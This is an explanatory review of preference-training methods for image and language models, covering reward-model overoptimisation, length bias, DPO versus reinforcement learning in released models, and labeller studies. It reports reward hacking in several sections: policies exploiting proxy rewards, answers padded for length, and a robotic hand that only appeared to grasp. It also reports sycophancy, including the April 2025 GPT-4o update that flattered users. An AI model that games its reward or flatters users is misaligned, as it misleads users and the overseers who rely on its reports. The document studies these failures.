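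Earlier work trained the model to reproduce its own pictures, giving more weight to those that scored well. This method relies on an approximate probability for the finished picture and ignores the steps that produced it. Black and colleagues found DDPO more effective, using rewards for aesthetic quality, for matching the prompt and for how well the image file compresses. Compressibility is a verifiable reward that doesn't depend on taste.

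DDPO has no KL penalty, though a similar method, DPOK, adds one at each step. Liu and colleagues describe such methods as unstable, particularly at large scale. The policy also has to generate each picture in full and store the intermediate images. PRDP, a more stable alternative, uses a supervised loss to train the model to predict the difference between two pictures' rewards. Shi and colleagues used much the same idea in place of PPO in their experiments on text. With this approach, reinforcement learning differs little from DPO except in where the scores and the pictures come from.

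Flow-GRPO, from 2025, applies GRPO to flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. Flow-matching models normally turn the same starting noise into the same picture every time, which leaves the policy nothing to explore. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the generation steps, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each picture's score with the group's average.

Image generators can also be adjusted directly to raise the reward score, without trial and error, which ordinary text generation does not allow. Many image reward models make it possible to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Methods such as DRaFT trace that information back through the denoising steps to adjust the generator. This makes more efficient use of each picture, but it increases the risk of high-scoring pictures that look worse.

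### Comparing methods on images

The evidence comparing these image methods is easy to over-interpret. Black and colleagues' result favours reinforcement learning over weighted imitation, but it doesn't include a comparison with Diffusion-DPO. Stable Diffusion 3, trained with Diffusion-DPO, outperformed DALL-E 3 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, but its new architecture may partly explain the result. In their survey, Liu and colleagues rate RLHF "high" for computing requirements and "low" for scalability, and DPO "moderate" for both, but these ratings are their own judgement and don't come from a common experiment. There is also less research on image models. In the survey's count of papers in January 2026, only 6.5% of alignment studies concerned diffusion models, and the rest concerned language models.

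The experiments on text suggest that, in a fair test on images, both methods would have to start from the same generator and the same human comparisons, with the reward model fitted to those comparisons alone. A third version would apply Diffusion-DPO to fresh pictures ranked by this reward model, to separate the effect of fresh data from that of the algorithm. The final evaluation should not use the reward model from training, because reinforcement learning raises that score directly and would have an advantage over DPO on stored pairs even if people saw no improvement in the pictures.

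## Experiments on what learned preferences get wrong

Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score. Human judges could provide one, but tracking quality across many training runs would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used another model in place of human judges.

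### A stand-in for true quality

The researchers treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the true quality of an output. They generated pairs of outputs and marked the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They then fitted a smaller reward model, the proxy, to 90,000 of these pairs, and used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxy. PPO did not use the gold score, so the researchers could use it to check whether a higher proxy score still meant better outputs.

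As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The gold score is then 1.14 at d = 3, peaks at 1.48 near d = 7.4, drops to 1.24 at d = 12 and is back to zero at about d = 20.

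The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The formula for this method is d × (a − b × d), with its own constants. They chose it using results for n up to 1,000, and it then also fit the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

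Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, outputs with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in proxy scores.

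Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than its usual justification suggests, because it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the gold score at a given distance from the start. This result may depend on the training settings.

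Collecting new labels during training should help more. If developers use them to retrain the reward model, dividing training into k equal stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. In the example above, four stages would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test these assumptions.

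*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

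They also proved a limit of this form for an idealised problem. The proof allows the policy to use the comparisons in any way, so it covers DPO as well as RLHF. But it assumes that the outputs' scores are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the outputs compared, whereas real networks can generalise to others. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted existing outputs and did not train a policy. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

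### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no proxy for a policy to exploit. Using the Reddit summaries and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, they compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each loss, which gave the policies different KL budgets, or limits on how far they could move from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

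With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with wide KL budgets did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted further than the larger ones at the same β and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. Gao's formula also fitted these curves, with the win rate in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The pattern appeared again when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues.

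The likely cause is that probability moves to bad outputs that appear in no preference pair, and the loss does not penalise those outputs. Developers can't easily detect this from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. To detect the problem, a developer would have to save the policy at intervals and have someone judge its outputs.

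This evidence is harder to interpret than the gold-model experiment, in which the same model labelled the data and judged the results. Here, people chose between the summaries and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect GPT-4 and the labellers judging summaries differently. Each win rate also comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points.

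The two studies also don't show whether PPO or DPO is more vulnerable to overoptimisation. The DPO study included no PPO runs, and KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve outputs and to make them worse. Picking the best of 60,000 outputs corresponds to a divergence of only about 10 nats.

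### Length as an unintended cue

A longer answer may be more informative, so some preference for length is reasonable. It becomes a problem when a policy learns to write longer answers instead of better ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length alone. They trained Llama 7B on three datasets, grouped its outputs by length into 20-token bands, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. This ruled out a large change in length as the cause of any gain within a band.

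They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an output's length was to a target. Language-model judges compared both kinds of policy with the fine-tuned starting model.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labellers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
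| Stack | Votes on forum answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Synthetic | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT outputs from before and after PPO were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain less by lengthening them.

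The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight outputs from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

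The preference data had a mild bias towards longer outputs, but the reward models trained on it had a much stronger one. People or automatic labels favoured the longer output in 56% to 63% of pairs. Among outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was between 0.55 and 0.72. In most of the pairs that the reward models learned most confidently, the longer output had won.

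DPO amplifies small differences in length too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. The chosen responses averaged 80 tokens in the dialogues and 38 in the summaries, compared with 76 and 35 for the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

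The implicit reward had little or no relationship to length on the stored outputs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on outputs from the trained policy. A developer who tested the reward only on stored pairs would have missed this relationship.

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting a cost per token from the reward and repeating the derivation of DPO. The resulting loss is

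loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + λ × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. In standard DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the update. With λ at 0.05, a pair whose chosen output is 10 tokens longer starts at 0.38, and one whose chosen output is 10 tokens shorter starts at 0.62. The policy therefore learns less from choices that length could explain.

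The correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same β. Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits other improvements. Among runs with similar average lengths, the corrected policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

One pair of training runs by Park and colleagues gives an indication of how much of DPO's gain came from length, though they did not calculate the share. On dialogue, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training lengthened the answers without improving them. The length-corrected run kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. *Length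 Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a different correction, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and also improved performance.

Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with corrections to PPO. Penalising length or discarding long outputs often stopped training from raising the reward at all. They also balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter outputs won equally often. On Stack, this cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred the result to standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it left a reward model with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

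Correcting for length does not prevent over-optimisation either. When Rafailov and colleagues (2024) applied Park's correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell. The policy must therefore have been exploiting other cues as well, and developers can penalise only cues that someone has identified.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar outputs

A learned preference needs to generalise to new outputs as the policy moves away from the stored pairs. Two studies trained separate reward models and DPO's implicit reward on the same pairs, starting from the same language models. They measured how often each ranked the better output higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

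*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) trained three language models on each of three datasets and tested them on other datasets. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject.

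| Study and training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, three datasets | Same dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| | Other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Razin and colleagues, general chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Razin and colleagues, maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
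| | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In Lin and colleagues' study, the separate reward model averaged 1 to 5 points higher than the implicit reward on datasets it wasn't trained on. This held for all nine combinations of model and training data, though not for every individual test set. The studies disagree about whether the implicit reward is also worse on familiar data, and they used different language models, so the size of that gap remains uncertain. A separate reward model isn't always the safer choice, since Razin and colleagues' chat-trained ones were 10 points less accurate than the implicit reward on maths and code.

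The implicit reward's weakness with new wording may come from its dependence on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, much as in likelihood displacement. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

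Razin and colleagues tested this with answers that either agreed or disagreed with a statement. After training to favour agreement, both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the separate reward model still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2%, meaning that it nearly always ranked disagreement higher.

This complicates Swamy and colleagues' explanation for online training's advantage, which is that judging is easier to learn than writing. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, although the model could not produce a single one. In this experiment, then, using the same network for writing did not make the implicit reward inaccurate. Swamy's argument could still explain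 why online training produces better policies, but it doesn't explain why the rewards differ in accuracy.

A more accurate reward can also improve the policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds on fresh outputs, using either a separate reward model or the policy's implicit reward to pick the pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after the first round to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that a policy improves less when its own implicit reward is used to pick the pairs.

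DPO removes the separate reward model, which developers can inspect and replace, but it can still learn the wrong preference. With RLHF, developers can measure how strongly the reward model's scores correlate with response length before training a policy, then refit or replace the reward model. With DPO, they can calculate the implicit reward, as Park and colleagues did, but by then the policy has already learned any bias the calculation reveals. To correct it, they have to change the data or the loss and train the policy again.

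### Errors that a gold model cannot expose

A gold model makes over-optimisation measurable because it gives every output one fixed score, but people are less consistent. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly changing a third of the labels, and the achievable gain still grew slowly with the number of comparisons. However, mistakes that most people make in the same direction don't average out over many labels as random noise tends to.

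Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching rewarded what they saw, so their labels were systematically wrong. Flattery can mislead raters in a similar way, as OpenAI discovered with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

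The gold model was also trained on human comparisons, so it may have the same biases. If it overrates long answers, extra length will register as a real improvement in the experiment. The outputs could then start getting worse for readers while the gold score is still rising.

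## What developers of released models chose

Many teams that release models publish which training method they chose and why. These reports show what experienced developers thought worth using, but they are observational evidence and can't isolate the effect of the method, because the developers also changed the data, the starting model and the goals from one model to the next.

### From PPO to DPO

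OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022, a year before DPO existed, so that choice is not evidence against DPO. Meta released Llama 2 only two months after the DPO paper appeared, and much of the model's preference training involved no PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat versions. Until the fourth, Meta used only rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling followed by ordinary fine-tuning on the best outputs. After that, it also applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the outputs selected from it.

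DPO's first well-known success came from a small team at Hugging Face. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that the team built on an open model from Mistral. The team took its preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, so it needed no human labellers.

Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried online algorithms such as PPO, but that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially on IFEval. That benchmark tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The paper gives the result in one sentence, without scores, so outsiders can't judge how fair the comparison was.

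Meta kept a reward model even though it trained with DPO. For each prompt, the policy generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected the best one for the next round of fine-tuning. In each of the six rounds, people compared new outputs from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used mainly the most recent ones for DPO, so that the pairs resembled the policy's current outputs. This was a slow version of the refreshed training that later proved very helpful in Meta's 2025 comparison, with people supplying the new labels.

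The developers also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a turn, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected output, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once. The developers suspected that this was why the model sometimes repeated its last words or stopped abruptly. They also added a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen output to counteract likelihood displacement. The DPO system that Meta preferred to PPO was therefore fairly elaborate, and it still relied on a reward model and fresh human judgements.

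The Allen Institute for AI published fuller comparisons in *Tulu 3* (2024), its report on a family of models built from Llama 3.1. The developers used DPO while developing their data because it was simpler and faster than PPO. They first compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their model.

| Training | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
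| None (starting model) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model. It was also tried the most times, and its scores varied more across those attempts than the best scores varied across methods. Training for one pass through the data instead of three raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3, with the other listed settings unchanged.

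Later, the team fitted a reward model to one of its DPO datasets and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average and took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times as much machine time. The developers trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that more work might have improved PPO. But a reward model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy will perform, so testing each candidate would have required another long PPO run. They chose DPO because experiments with it took less machine time, and did not establish that its best result would beat PPO's.

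### Where the preference pairs came from

Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all used DPO, but "chosen" meant something different in each.

| Model | Who wrote the two outputs | What made one of them the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Two different versions of the model, from the latest round | A person preferred it |
| Tülu 3 | Models from a mixed pool, sometimes including the policy's own starting model | GPT-4o gave it the highest average rating |
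| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model wrote it |

Meta's annotators used a four-point scale to rate how strongly they preferred one answer over the other, and the developers discarded pairs in the two weakest categories. Annotators could also edit the preferred answer, which produced a third response ranked above the other two. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English conversation and questions.

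For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean became the chosen output, and a randomly selected lower-scoring one became the rejected output. Because the mean gives all four qualities equal weight, an honest but unhelpful answer could tie with a helpful but dishonest one. The choice of judge made little difference, as the trained policies' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3 across the five judge models tested.

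The *Olmo 3* team built preference pairs for its reasoning model without a judge, assuming that a 32-billion-parameter model's output was better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Fine-tuning on the larger model's outputs alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, apparently because the policy had already learned from better examples. Training the policy with DPO to prefer those outputs over the smaller model's instead raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. The team concluded that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either output.

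The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday conversation, also used pairs ranked by a GPT model. Using a better judge and stronger models to write the responses did not improve results at first, probably because nearly all the responses were good. The developers then always included a response from a weak model and used the worst response as the rejected one. In the conversational pairs, they also limited the difference in length to 100 tokens to keep the model from becoming long-winded.

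It is reasonable to expect a much larger model to reason better about a maths problem, but preferring its summary or poem does not explain what makes that output better. DPO's success in Olmo 3 shows that the method is useful for transferring ability from existing models. That success is only indirect evidence that DPO learns human taste well.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Tülu 3's developers returned to PPO after the DPO stage, with verifiable rewards. The policy earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts covering maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints. Adding a reward model's score to the automatic check made the results noisier and generally worse, so the developers left the score out. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO took 80 GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning run took 520. For the 70-billion-parameter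 model, DPO took about 1,200 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 2,900.

Olmo 3 follows the same order but uses a variant of GRPO in place of PPO. Its developers tested whether the DPO stage was still worthwhile by running each combination on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Training | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
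| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO improved programming more than reinforcement learning did, but only reinforcement learning improved instruction following. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, DPO raised the score from 67.8 to 75.1, while reinforcement learning raised it from 67.8 to only 70.7. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, DPO lowered the score by 2 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 5. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences are uncertain, but the results gave the developers a reason to keep both stages.

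DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained mainly with reinforcement learning. As Lambert outlines it, DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without any fine-tuning, producing R1-Zero, which it used to seed reasoning behaviour. R1 itself went through fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on the best of its own outputs, and a final round of reinforcement learning. His outline contains no DPO stage.

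### Specialists merged into one model

In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models and then combining them. Xiaomi introduced the approach with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for the approach: training on one skill tended to damage others, and existing ways of combining specialists lost much of what they had learned.

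After ordinary fine-tuning, the developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each of several areas, including search, coding, maths and safety. The final model, the student, then wrote its own answers, and the teacher for that area assessed every token. The advantage of a token is

log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.1, the advantage is −0.69. An advantage for each token is much more informative than one score for a finished answer. By default, the developers also add an advantage calculated from an ordinary reward, as in GRPO.

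The merged student scored 94.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 89.3 before merging and 93.9 for the best teacher. Its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The developers list no specialist teacher for writing, and the best teacher on that test was the student's own earlier version. The student also remained 6 points behind its best teacher on BrowseComp, a web-research test. The developers' claim that merging preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area is therefore too strong.

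Other developers soon adopted the approach. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 followed related designs. Lambert adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to the list. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes an engineering model with four teachers, where only the teacher assigned to a kind of task guides the outputs for it.

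Some developers still use DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Olmo 3, by contrast, went through DPO before reinforcement learning. The Cantonese models that Cheng and colleagues released in 2026 also went through both. DPO may also contribute indirectly to merged models, since developers train the specialist models with older kinds of recipe, according to Lambert.

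Model judges now do much of the scoring for tasks with no checkable answer. MiMo's judge compares each response with a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Olmo 3's judge scores general quality from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer. Lambert describes reliance on such judges as typical of current reinforcement learning.

### How far the return to reinforcement learning applies to subjective tasks

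Reinforcement learning now uses more GPU-hours than pretraining in some models. Most of the reasons developers give for using it concern tasks where a program can check the result, so its heavy use does not necessarily count against DPO. Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, similarly describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and verifiable rewards as a way to improve performance on checkable tasks.

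The table compares each Olmo 3 model's benchmark scores after DPO and after reinforcement learning, on maths (AIME 2025) and general conversation (AlpacaEval).

| Model | AIME 2025, after DPO | AIME 2025, final | AlpacaEval, after DPO | AlpacaEval, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 62.7 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (longer run) | 70.7 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
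| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 20.4 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.3 | 57.9 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Maths scores improved every time, and conversation scores usually fell. Olmo 3.1 Think is the same 32-billion-parameter run as Olmo 3 Think, extended from 750 steps to 2,300. The extension raised the maths score by 5.6 points and lowered the conversation score by a further 5.1. AlpacaEval scores typically vary by a little over a point between repeated tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger falls. They occurred even though about a fifth of the reasoning models' prompts were general chat, rewarded by a model judge. A lower score from AlpacaEval's judge doesn't prove that people would like the answers less, but it doesn't support the idea that the final stage improved conversation.

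The cause may lie more in what the developers rewarded than in the algorithm they used. In a smaller experiment, the Olmo team found that reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone lowered AlpacaEval scores, while a mixture that included conversations scored by a judge kept them high.

Reinforcement learning can also do well on open-ended tasks when the reward comes from human preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B against reward models fitted to human comparisons. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each output's score with the average of the other outputs to the same prompt, because an earlier paper had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO. With a reward model for English, the Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, and the WildBench score for creative tasks rose from 55.5 to 65.0. With a multilingual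 reward model and its own prompts, Arena-Hard reached only 69.8, so the choice of preference data made a large difference under the same algorithm. These results are more relevant to subjective quality than any maths result, although both tests were judged by models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how a preference signal went wrong in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

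OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on good answers, then runs reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

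The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on the votes, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 2. If the votes have a weight of 0.25, the frank answer wins 2 to 1.5. If their weight rises to 0.75, the flattering answer wins 2.5 to 2, although neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or the results of training without the votes, so the votes' exact contribution is unknown.

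OpenAI did not find the problem before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users, which relied on measures such as thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to vote for answers that agree with them, a test based on their votes will count extra agreement as an improvement. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

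Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the measured results look good.

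Preference pairs built from the same votes could have taught a DPO policy the same habit, so the episode doesn't favour DPO over RLHF. DPO can increase agreement even without such votes. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found that agreement with a user's stated opinion rose in every pipeline. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of Olmo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating an opinion went from 19 points to 42. OpenAI already had a written criterion that would have counted against the update, but it had no test for that criterion and gave the votes more weight than the judgement of the testers who were closest to applying it.

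### Limits of this record

Developers don't disclose everything about how they trained and selected their models. OpenAI names the kinds of reward signal it uses but gives no data or weights and doesn't report which alternatives it rejected. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use merged specialists, but he is an outsider, and OpenAI's own accounts of the GPT-4o update predate that recipe. Even open reports leave out part of the selection. The Olmo team used informal "vibe tests" to help choose its final versions. For the Instruct model, it ran reinforcement learning from two DPO versions, one with the best average score and one that the developers preferred for reasons the benchmark tables don't show.

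Developers also copy each other's recipes, so five models that use DPO are not five independent tests of it. Tülu 3's developers adapted UltraFeedback's method of building preference pairs and took their initial PPO settings from Ivison and colleagues. Lambert lists Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 among his own projects. The 2026 models made by merging specialists also share a recent common source.

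None of these reports describes a controlled test either. Such a test would train two versions of one model, one with RLHF and one with DPO, on the same human comparisons and with equal effort, then have users compare the finished versions. Tülu 3's second experiment comes closest, but its reward model was untuned, its preference labels came largely from GPT-4o, and its results were judged on benchmarks rather than by users.

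## Studies of human judges comparing summaries and images

RLHF and DPO both train a policy towards the standard that judges applied in practice, which can differ from the one the developers intended. OpenAI ran into this problem in its first work on summaries. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers hired through Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

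The labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summaries even more often, in 97% and 89% of cases, and they chose those three sentences over the policy's summaries more than half the time.

The instructions asked for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They told labellers to mark down information that did not appear in the original, but they didn't mention copying. In *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI attributes the copying to having asked labellers only to ensure accuracy. The instructions were broader than that, but copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying policy was accurate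 in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more.

Accuracy only partly explained why labellers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do. Collecting labels continuously during training made quality control so difficult that the researchers failed to catch the habit in time. On the Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 61% of the time, compared with 46% for two labellers and 25% for random guessing. Researchers agreed with labellers much less often than with each other, though the paper gives the figure as 46% in its text and 38% in a table.

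### Defining a good summary

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into the definition and the labellers. They began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing their disagreements with a few labellers, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities, with more weight on those near the top:

1. the summary represents the post well
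2. it is clear
3. it is accurate
4. it serves the same purpose as the post
5. it is concise
6. it matches the post's style

The researchers gave no exact weights and expected labellers to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback.

New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked too slowly or disagreed too often with the researchers did not continue. In the main task, labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then used a nine-point scale to record which summary they preferred and how confident they were, although the reward model's loss used only the preference.

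For evaluation, labellers also rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales.

| Scale | Question | Meaning of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it include the important information? | At least one important point is missing |
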